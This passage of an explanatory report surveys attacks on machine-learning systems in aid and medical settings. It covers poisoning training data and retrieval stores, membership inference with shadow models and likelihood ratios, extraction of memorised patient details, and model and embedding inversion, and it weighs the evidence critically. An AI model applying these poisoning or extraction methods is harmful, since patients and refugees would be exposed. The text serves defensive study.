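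Crisis triage is one of the three scenarios with low confidence. An insider alters 300 to 500 records from past emergencies so that a model underestimates a certain group's chances of survival. In the next emergency, the model gives that group lower priority for ventilators and intensive-care beds. Staff are too busy to audit it, and people attribute the deaths to hard choices. The explanation of why nobody would notice is convincing, but the estimate of 300 to 500 records is less so. The group also appears in genuine records, which pull the model's estimates back towards the truth, so this attack is more like moving the cut-off than planting a backdoor. The number of altered records needed would probably grow with the size of the archive.

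Abtahi and colleagues also say detection would take 6 to 12 months for the radiology attack, more than a year for crisis triage and three to five years for organ allocation. These are expert estimates, since there were no known incidents to measure.

### Six ways in

An insider needs only a job that involves creating or editing records that later become training data. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators, any of whom could add a few hundred poisoned samples over weeks or months without touching the model or its code. In Lebanon, the most useful job for an attacker would have been on the spending survey, because its 4,364 answers were the labels. Matching the number in the language-model experiments would have meant falsifying 250 interviews, nearly 6% of the total, although an attack on a simple weighted sum might need fewer.

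A form open to the public is easier to reach but harder to exploit, because the attacker has to submit believable entries and the agency has to train on them. In Lebanon, registering false households would not have been enough, because only about one registered household in 53 was surveyed. If the sample was random, an attacker would have needed about 13,000 false registrations to get 250 false households into it. In the hypothetical attack on medical transcription, 200 to 500 people visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000. Abtahi and colleagues know of no precedent for it.

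Labelling contractors write or grade the examples that developers use for fine-tuning, the stage at which Souly and colleagues needed the fewest poisoned examples. An attacker would have to get hired as a contractor or bribe one, and then get several dozen consistent examples past quality checks. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied how practical it is to poison web pages. A contractor who can change only the labels, as in the FLIP attack, has a harder task.

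Scraped web pages are open to anyone, but most of what an attacker posts never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues followed the route for comments under web pages. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts. Automated posting makes that feasible, but Graf and colleagues did not post to real sites, where spam controls might block many comments. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact.

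Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker who knows which addresses are on the list can buy expired ones and change what later users download from them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of one list of 400 million images this way would cost about $60.

A base model from an outside supplier may already be compromised. Most hospitals and aid agencies cannot train a large model themselves, so they adapt one from a company or a public website. An attacker could work for the supplier, poison the supplier's data, or publish an altered copy for others to download. Someone who can edit the model's weights does not need poisoned data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights while maintaining its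 performance on other biomedical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements.

Attacking a retrieval store requires the least poisoned data, because the attacker does not have to influence training. The attacker needs to get a document into the store that resembles the expected question closely enough for the search to select it and that contains the answer the attacker wants. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which five planted documents per question produced the chosen answer more than 90% of the time. At an aid agency, the attacker might be a caseworker, or an applicant whose letters staff scan into the files. Each set of planted documents affects only the questions it matches, and staff can end the attack by deleting the documents.

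### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models through public data is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspected they were aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

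In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on obscure subjects where better sources were scarce. Many chatbots search the web as they answer, so a reference to a Pravda page may come from that search and does not show that the network has changed any model's weights.

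Poison Fountain, a project The Register reported on in January 2026, openly tries to poison AI models. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to link to corrupted text, including computer code with subtle errors, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The 250-document result helped inspire the project, but faulty code without a trigger is closer to the general damage that Halder and colleagues studied, where the share of poisoned data matters. There appears to be no public evidence that the project has harmed a model.

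No data poisoning attack on a system that holds patient, benefit or refugee records appears to have been publicly confirmed. Abtahi and colleagues offer the SolarWinds attack as a real-world precedent. In that attack, intruders tampered with a software company's updates and reached thousands of organisations, but it involved no training data. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because poisoning is hard to notice.

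## Can an attacker tell whether a person's record was used in training?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record, or a close copy of it, and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The harm comes from revealing that the person shares whatever the people in the training data have in common.

If an HIV clinic trains a model on its own patients, everyone in the training data has HIV. An insurer that knows a man's age, weight and blood results could learn his diagnosis by showing that those figures were in the training data. If a family's record was used to train a refugee programme's model, the family must have registered, and revealing this could endanger them if the attacker is the government they fled. A negative result would reveal much less, because the training data comes from a survey that never includes most families in a registry like Lebanon's.

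A model can also reveal sensitive facts about people who were never in its training data. If it learns that a certain blood result usually goes with HIV, anyone can apply that pattern to any patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue that no useful model can avoid this, and focus instead on the extra risk people take when they let someone train a model on their data.

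### Shadow models

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. But an attacker who sees a confidence of 96% cannot tell whether the model was trained on that record or the case is just easy. Shokri and colleagues introduced a way to find out. The attacker trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, and so knows exactly which records each one was trained on.

The attacker starts with records that resemble the target's training data and trains each shadow model on some of them, preferably with the same method or commercial service that produced the target. They query every shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the answers "in" or "out". They use these labelled answers to train a separate program, the attack model. The attacker then queries the target with the person's record and passes the answer to the attack model, which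 classifies it as "in" or "out".

Real records help an attacker but aren't essential. In some experiments, Shokri and colleagues made up records by drawing each field at random from its overall distribution in the population. In others, they started with random records and altered them until the target model classified them with high confidence.

One test used hospital discharge records from Texas. Google's machine-learning service trained a model on 10,000 of them to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone, using facts such as age, diagnosis and cause of injury. The attack used ten shadow models. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records it flagged as members were members. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the test records were members. The model was overfitted, meaning it did better on its training records (66% correct) than on new ones (51%), which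 made the attack easier.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack model in that test applied the same standard to every patient with the same procedure. This is a weakness, because almost any model will be confident about a routine case, while an unusual case may get high confidence only from a model that trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed an attack that sets a separate standard for each record:

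1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, with the person's record in half of the samples.
2. Query each shadow model with the record and note p, its confidence in the correct answer. Convert p to a score, log(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve and raw confidences do not.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
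4. Query the target with the record, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio, Λ, which is how many times more probable the score is if the record was used in training than if it was not.

Suppose the scores for one patient's record average 3 when it was in training and 1 when it was not, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target gives a score of 3.2, which corresponds to a confidence of about 96%. Then

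Λ = exp(((3.2 − 1)² − (3.2 − 3)²) / 2) = exp(2.4) ≈ 11

The score is about 11 times more probable if the clinic trained on this patient's record.

Most of the computation goes into training the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 of them in most experiments. For a small image model, each took about six minutes to train, or roughly 26 hours in total if trained one after another, and the same set could be used to test every record in the collection. An attacker can reduce the computation by training all the shadow models without the records being tested, then checking whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. For a large language model, training even one shadow model can take too much computation.

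### What a ratio of 11 proves

The ratio is not the probability that the patient was in the training data. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the attacker's candidates who are members. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after the test = Λ × odds before the test

If half of the candidates are members, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 11 to 99, a probability of only about 10%.

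A low base rate therefore gives people some protection when an attacker runs a whole city's records through the model, but it gives much less to someone already under suspicion. If an acquaintance saw the patient enter the clinic's building, the attacker may start from nearly even odds. A 10% probability can also lead to harm if the attacker is willing to act on it, for example by detaining or questioning everyone on the list.

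### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are members, and everyone's scores follow the two curves in the example. A cut-off of 2, halfway between the averages, classifies 84% of people correctly. It flags 84 members, but also about 1,570 non-members, so only 5% of the people flagged were in the training data.

With a cut-off of 4.09, the attack flags 14 members and about 10 non-members, so more than half of the people it flags are members. Its true positive rate is only 14%, but its false positive rate is 0.1%. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, this stricter attack would be 57% accurate and the other 84%, even though the stricter attack produces a far more useful list for the attacker.

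Carlini and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. In their example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first exposes anyone.

They found the same problem in a real attack that flags the records on which the model makes the smallest errors. The attack was about 60% accurate on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of members and the method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%, although their average accuracies were similar, at 63.8% and 59.6%.

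Even these stricter tests can overstate how well an attack works. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on models trained with more care to avoid overfitting. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| How the model was trained | Accuracy on new images | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
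|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| Similar measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The measures, which included randomly altering the images during training and randomly switching off parts of the network, made the attack much weaker without reducing the model's accuracy. On a table of shopping records, which is closer in form to an aid registry, similar measures cut the share of members found from 4.5% to 0.8%, though the model's accuracy fell by nearly two points. These measures offer no guarantee, whereas differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how well any membership attack can do.

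The figures in the table also apply only to an attacker who can choose the best cut-off by looking at the target's scores on known members. A real attacker has to estimate the cut-off from shadow models. When Jebreel and colleagues did this for the second model in the table, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. On average, 91% of flagged records were members when the base rate was 10%, and 67% when it was 1%. The 67% figure varied greatly between target models. Repeating the whole experiment with different random choices also produced largely different sets of flagged records, so a single run is weak evidence about any individual.

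### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. Several early studies reported high success rates, but many of them tested the attacks badly. Model developers rarely publish their training data or set aside similar text for testing, so researchers had to assemble their own collections of members and non-members, which often differed in date or topic.

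Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building "blind" attacks that never query the model. In a collection called WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. A program that used only the words on each page found 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The best published attack that used a model had found 43.2%. Blind attacks also beat the best reported results on seven other collections, including one whose members and non-members were research papers posted only a month apart. Papers from the later month were about 25 times more likely to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI had just released.

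These results show only that the earlier tests could not measure whether language models keep their training data private. Some later tests have the same problem. The headline result of *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) is a true positive rate of 87.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, on a version of WikiMIA. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) took some non-members from events after the model's original training and made others by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. A model could respond differently to these non-members because they are new or false, whether or not it had trained on the records they were compared with.

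A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source. To ensure this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained their own models, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million examples of web text. Because the split was random, members and non-members could not differ systematically in date or topic. The team trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models for each target.

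They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and the two curves in the clinic example would give 0.92. When the models were trained on the usual amount of text for their size, with each text used once, as is common in large training runs, the highest AUC was 0.699. AUC did not rise steadily with model size, and the attack on the largest model reached 0.553. More passes through the same text made the attack stronger. For one model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

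The attack found a real but weak signal. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the training data were actually there. Half of the texts in the pool were in the training data, so random guessing would have found about 500. If the share had been one in a hundred, only about one in 40 of the texts flagged at the same cut-off would have been in the training data. Predictions about individual texts also changed with the order in which the model had seen its training data.

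In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers publish all the training data. For each of nine kinds of text, they matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They rejected any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. As a check, they ran a blind attack like those of Das and colleagues, which scored an average AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

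Shi and colleagues tried 18 attacks on these models, and the best scored an average AUC of 0.68. The 15 that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. One of the simplest did best. It compares how well the model predicts a text with how much ordinary file-compression software can shrink it. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the members to the non-members, AUC rose for some attacks and fell for others, by as much as 0.42.

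Some text was much easier to detect, so a low average can hide a high risk for one part of the data. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on one set of school maths problems, compared with 0.57 on mathematical pages from the web. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference.

Hayes and colleagues ran a strong attack on fairly small models, while Shi and colleagues tested larger models with attacks that need less computation and no shadow models. Both groups' attacks had limited success in ordinary conditions. This evidence suggests that an outsider would struggle to prove that a particular web page was in a large model's original training data, although nobody has run the strongest attack on models as large as today's leading ones.

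### Fine-tuning on a small private set

A hospital or aid agency is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own notes than to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning is riskier for the people in the notes because the dataset is small and training often passes through it several times. For some fine-tuned models, the risk to each record falls only as a power law as the number of examples grows. The attacker may also have the original model and can use it to check how the system behaved before fine-tuning.

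Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use that comparison in an attack that needs no shadow models. The attacker runs a text through the original and fine-tuned models once each, and looks only at the places where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. Suppose a case note says that a family arrived in March. The fine-tuned model's first guess is "January", but it gives "March" a probability of 9%, up from 2% in the original model. The guess is still wrong, but the increase suggests that the model may have trained on this note. The attack adds up the increases and decreases over all such places, on a logarithmic scale:

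score = total increase / total decrease

A high score points to membership. Correct guesses are less useful, because both models usually give the right token a high probability there.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on encyclopedia text in three passes, then tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the same collection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 66.3% of members, while the best earlier method found 17.5%. At 0.1%, it found 14.0%, about the same share as at the strict cut-off in the clinic example. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, the 1% setting would flag about 66 members and 99 non-members.

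The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA, which needs less computation, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. On news articles, again at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members found fell from 82.6% with full fine-tuning to 1.5% with LoRA for GPT-2, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights. LoRA is therefore a sensible choice for an agency with sensitive notes, but it does not remove the risk. On a different set of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of members in a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA.

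Another attack published the same month supports the finding that fine-tuned models leak. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare the two models over many short stretches of text and count how many of those stretches suggest membership. Across eleven datasets, their attack identified an average of 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

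Both attacks need the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which a caseworker using a chat window would not normally see. Withholding them does not stop every attack. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to write four multiple-choice questions about each record and gave them to a fine-tuned model. If the model got at least two right, they counted the record as a member. On synthetic medical records, divided at random or otherwise evenly into members and non-members, the average AUC was 0.815. But with four options per question, a model that guessed at random would get two or more right 26% of the time, so an attacker who relied on this rule would wrongly identify many people whose records were not used in training.

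## Can personal information be extracted from a trained model?

In an extraction attack, the attacker has only part of a record, or none of it, and tries to get the rest from the model, whereas membership inference starts with the complete record.

Personal information can be extracted from language models because they memorise some of their training text. To measure memorisation, researchers usually take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to models trained on coded health records. The tokens in these records are events such as diagnoses and prescriptions, so an attacker who knew the start of a patient's history might obtain later events from the model.

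A model can complete a standard phrase without having seen the document being matched, so an exact match does not always prove memorisation. Researchers can test for memorisation by planting random records in the training data. Nobody could guess a random sequence, so a model that reproduces one must have memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people who cite this research, including in lawsuits, sometimes claim more than the evidence supports.

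### What makes a model memorise

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Medical notes are repetitive because clinicians often copy parts of an old note into a new one. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) examined the passages that a model had copied from its training notes. Of the passages that revealed something about a particular patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

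Training repeatedly on a small dataset has a similar effect. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records to diagnose disease. One model's accuracy kept improving until the seventh pass, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. After seven passes, 7.5% of its outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the training records. After ten, 11.6% did, and accuracy had begun to fall. Stopping training when accuracy peaks therefore prevents some memorisation, but much of it remains.

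Larger models also memorise more. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested four models of different sizes on the same 500 documents, each containing an email address or phone number. The smallest, with 410 million weights, revealed 5.6% of them, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, revealed 16.6%.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) found that repetitive text, such as form emails, and highly unusual text were especially easy to extract. The unusual text was vulnerable because its opening words leave few plausible ways to continue.

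Deleting duplicates from training data may not protect individuals. Maricato compared two versions of a model with 2.8 billion weights and found that the version trained on the original data revealed 12.8% of the identifiers, while the version trained on deduplicated data revealed 14.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the second version made about one and a half passes through its smaller dataset, and this repetition may have cancelled out some of the benefit of deduplication.

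### Generating text and picking out the real records

An attacker who wants anything the model has memorised can generate many outputs and keep those most likely to be real. To identify them, the attacker can use the same signals as in membership inference, such as unusually high confidence in text that is otherwise hard to predict. Agreement between outputs is another clue. Maricato generated 24 continuations of one memorised document and got only six different versions, clustered around the true text, whereas all 24 continuations of another document were different.

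In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT at low cost. Companies have since added safeguards. Even so, in 2025 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages of books from four commercial models, although most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Popular books probably appear many times in training data, whereas a private person's details may appear only once, so this result is weak evidence about whether those details can be extracted.

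Maricato's test is closer to that case. It used Pythia, an older family of openly available models whose training data is public. Each model received the text that came just before an identifier and generated 32 continuations. A model might produce very common addresses after any text, so Maricato also prompted each model with unrelated text and counted a leak only if the identifier appeared after its original text but not after the unrelated text. The largest model leaked 83 of the 500 identifiers. The rate was 35.8% for computer code and similar files, and 12.1% for ordinary prose, which is closer to a case note.

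In the same study, no method based on sampling the model's outputs was significantly better at membership inference than a program that never queried the model. A model can therefore look safe on average and still reveal some people's exact details. However, the attacker needs the text that precedes the identifier, which an outsider may not have. Nobody has published a comparable count for today's leading commercial models, whose training data is secret.

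### How many queries would it take?

Liu and colleagues explain why a text's risk of membership inference can differ from its risk of extraction. Membership inference depends on how much training increased the text's probability under the model, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training.

Suppose training raises the chance that a model will output a certain phone number, given the right prompt, from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The increase is strong evidence of membership, but an attacker would need about 100,000 attempts to see the number. Suppose instead that the probability of a standard clinic letter rises from 40% to 44%. This increase is almost useless for membership inference, even though the model produces the letter in nearly half of attempts. The letter matters less for privacy, because text that a model could produce without training on it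 rarely reveals much about one person.

Their proposed measure is the number of queries an attacker would need. A model meets the standard for a chosen b if extracting any protected passage of a given length takes at least 2ᵇ attempts on average. To estimate b, they look at each token of a passage in turn and note its rank, r, among the model's predictions for that position. A rank of 1 means the correct token is the model's first choice. The highest possible chance of extracting a passage of l tokens in one attempt is then

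p = (1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/rₗ), and b = −log₂ p

The easiest passage in the protected data sets the value of b for the whole model. For example, if the correct token ranks first at seven positions in a ten-token passage and second at the other three, p is 1/8 and b is 3. An attacker would need eight attempts on average, and would have a 74% chance of success within ten:

1 − (1 − 1/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

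This measure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes an attacker who can adjust the model's settings at every token to suit the right answer, which a real attacker does not know, but it is useful for comparing defences. With a budget of 2³² attempts (about 4 billion), an attacker could extract 20% of the book passages tested from the original Llama-3.1-8B. After further training to follow instructions and avoid copying, the figure was 0.4%. Limiting the probabilities that users could see reduced it to 0.03%. Liu and colleagues ran these tests on open models that they controlled, not on a live service.

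### Models trained on patients' notes

Early tests on medical models were fairly reassuring. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues used simple prompts on BERT, an early language model that they had trained on hospital notes, and could not recover meaningful information about patients. Results from newer models, which generate whole documents, are less reassuring.

Li and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights the opening of each of its 10,000 training records. The model reproduced 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations, a total of 3,192 pieces of protected health information. The researchers checked each item against the original record. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 30 protected items that their detection software had missed, as well as 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use or a family relationship.

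Some of the overlap did not come from memorisation. When prompted with 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model produced a 30-token match in 28.2% of its outputs, compared with 7.2% for the same model before fine-tuning. The counts also do not show how many patients an outsider could identify, because some of the names may have been doctors' and the attacker already had the beginning of each record.

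Ronaghi and colleagues tested less privileged attackers. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients, with the names left in. They prompted it to write a note about a particular patient, supplying different amounts of background, and used GPT-5 to check whether the result disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses. For comparison, they did the same with patients who were matched to the first group by age, sex and number of notes, but whose notes were not in the training data.

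The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is chance, this time for ranking a patient with the diagnosis above one without it. The last column compares the patients in the training data with the matched patients outside it.

| What the attacker knows | AUC, abortion | AUC, HIV | Average AUC, six diagnoses | Average gain from being in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
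| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the last visit | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Public facts were nearly useless for extracting patients' information from the model, but the details in an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might see, were enough to expose some patients. Given those details, the model copied at least one passage from the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. About 36% of the copied text was boilerplate, such as lists of normal findings, so the amount of copying overstates the harm.

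These AUC figures cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. Averaged over all prompts tested, about a third of outputs mentioned HIV, and about a third mentioned abortion. When an output based on appointment details disclosed an abortion, it was correct 98% of the time. But half the test patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.8% of patients in the training data. At that lower rate, about 80% of such disclosures would be correct, which is still accurate enough to harm someone.

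This is good evidence that a medical model can reveal a named patient's diagnosis. The rate could be much lower elsewhere, because every patient in this training data had at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, nobody had removed identifying details, and the model had not received the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

### Working backwards from a dose

An attacker can also learn a fact about someone without recovering any training text. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied models that recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The researchers showed that an attacker with the model, a patient's dose and some basic facts about the patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. They called this model inversion, because the attacker works backwards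 from the output to an unknown input.

Suppose 20% of people have a gene variant that makes them sensitive to warfarin. For a certain patient, the model recommends 20 mg a week with the variant and 35 mg without it, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 mg. The patient actually takes 21 mg. That dose fits the first recommendation much better than the second:

0.2 × exp(−(21 − 20)² / 98) ≈ 0.198

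0.8 × exp(−(21 − 35)² / 98) ≈ 0.108

The probability that the patient has the variant is 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.108), or about 65%, up from 20%.

Inversion can be exact when the attacker sees the model's output. Someone who had the Lebanese model's weights, a household's score and every fact about the household except the share of members with a disability could try each possible share and see which one gave that score. This would work for any household in the registry, including those the survey left out, as long as the model gave disability some weight.

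One objection is that this is statistical inference, not a leak of the patient's record, since the model would make the same prediction if the hospital had never used that record.

A fair test therefore compares the attack with what the attacker could have guessed anyway. Liu and colleagues express the advantage as

advantage = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the chance of guessing correctly from population statistics and p₁ is the chance with the model. If a neighbour would be right 80% of the time without the model and 85% with it, the advantage is 0.25. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans found that attackers who could only query a model rarely learned anything beyond such guesses. Attackers who held the weights could reliably identify some people with a sensitive attribute whom statistics alone would have missed.

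The study by Ronaghi and colleagues compared matched patients inside and outside the training data. With only public facts, the attack did equally well on both, so those results were inferences about groups of patients. The gain of 0.22 from adding appointment details came from the patients' own notes.

The objection is correct about the cause, but an accurate guess can still lead an insurer or a militia to harm someone. Such guesses also require a different remedy. Leaving a person's record out of training prevents disclosures that come from training on that record, but it doesn't prevent accurate guesses about the person, which depend on who can use the model and what it predicts.

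### Leaks that need no memorisation

With a retrieval store, the user's question determines which passages the model receives. If the software does not check permissions first, a caseworker who asks about one family may receive text from another family's file. Instructing the model to keep the passages confidential is weak protection, because the model still has the full text and a user can word a request in many ways. Searching only the files that the user is allowed to read is safer.

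The store can also leak through its index. To find relevant passages, software usually converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker who steals the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the stolen one, and repeatedly corrects the text to bring the two closer. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and could recover patients' full names from clinical notes. The attacker needs access to the program that made the embeddings, and longer passages are harder to recover. An embedding of a case note still needs the same protection as the note, even though it looks meaningless to a person.

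A model restricted to short answers can still leak personal information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines Jev, a commercial model that returns only a choice from a list, the probability of "yes", or a score. Applications send it background information that their users cannot see. The researchers could infer private attributes by wording their inputs so that Jev's answers depended on this hidden information. An aid agency that used such a model to direct enquiries might send it an applicant's whole file and show the applicant only the name of a department, but each answer could still reveal a little of the file.

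### Poison that exposes other people's records

In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker who poisons a training set by adding data can make the model leak more about other people's records. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the data made some attacks on chosen records ten to a hundred times more effective. The method improved membership inference, attribute inference and extraction attacks.

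*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to secrets the attacker has never seen. The attacker knows whose record to target and how the form is laid out, but not the number in one field. They add copies of the form with wrong numbers, designed so that training makes the model treat those numbers as unlikely. The genuine record makes the true number more likely, so it ends up as the only likely answer. After training, the attacker gives the model the form up to the missing number and lets it continue.

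The researchers planted 100 invented secrets, such as Social Security and credit card numbers, in the training data of nine models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. They used 100 poisoned records for each secret. The table shows the range across the models. A secret with a 10% chance of appearing in one output has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten outputs.

| What the attacker controls | Secrets with over a 10% chance of appearing | Secrets with over a 50% chance of appearing |
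|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no poisoning) | 0–15% | 0–1% |
| Some of the training data | 92–100% | 54–100% |
| One of ten sites that train a shared model | 97–100% | 83–100% |
| The training process | 100% | 99–100% |

Scores on standard reasoning tests hardly changed in most cases, so those tests would not have revealed the attack. The third row describes federated learning, in which sites such as hospitals send updates to a shared model but keep their records on site. One dishonest site could expose patients at the others, even without reconstructing records from the updates.

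The assumptions favour the attacker. An attacker who poisons only the data needs a model similar to the victim's to design the records. The victim also made 20 passes through the data, many more than the three that Ronaghi and colleagues used. The attack works best on a number in a fixed format, such as a registration number, and the study did not test it on a free-text account of why a family fled.

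Al Mamun and colleagues also tested the attack on GPT-2 Small trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The model did not produce the secret at any setting they tried. They then used a second method, which scores candidate numbers by how much the model's error rises when a few digits change. They reported that this method defeats differential privacy.

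Their claim is broader than their results support. The true number ranked first only in the two runs with the least noise, which had infinite ε and therefore no privacy guarantee. It scored below the average decoy at ε = 10 and ε = 100, and slightly above it at ε = 500. But the experiment covered one secret in one small model, so it cannot show that these settings are safe in general. The protection also raised the model's prediction error on new text, from 0.71 in the run with the least noise to 4.81 at ε = 10.

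## Does removing names make data anonymous?

A model cannot memorise a name that is missing from its training data, so organisations often remove names before they train a model or share records. They usually replace each name with a code, which is called pseudonymisation. The codes can still be traced back to people, either through a list that matches codes to names or through the formula that produced the codes. For example, if an agency converts phone numbers into codes with a publicly known formula, anyone can run every possible phone number through the formula to find the one that gives a particular code, even if the agency keeps no list.

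Data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably identify the people in it by any route, which is a higher standard than removing names. The difference matters legally because the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, tells organisations in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

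### Six households made to look alike

Suppose an agency gives a research partner these six records, with codes in place of names.

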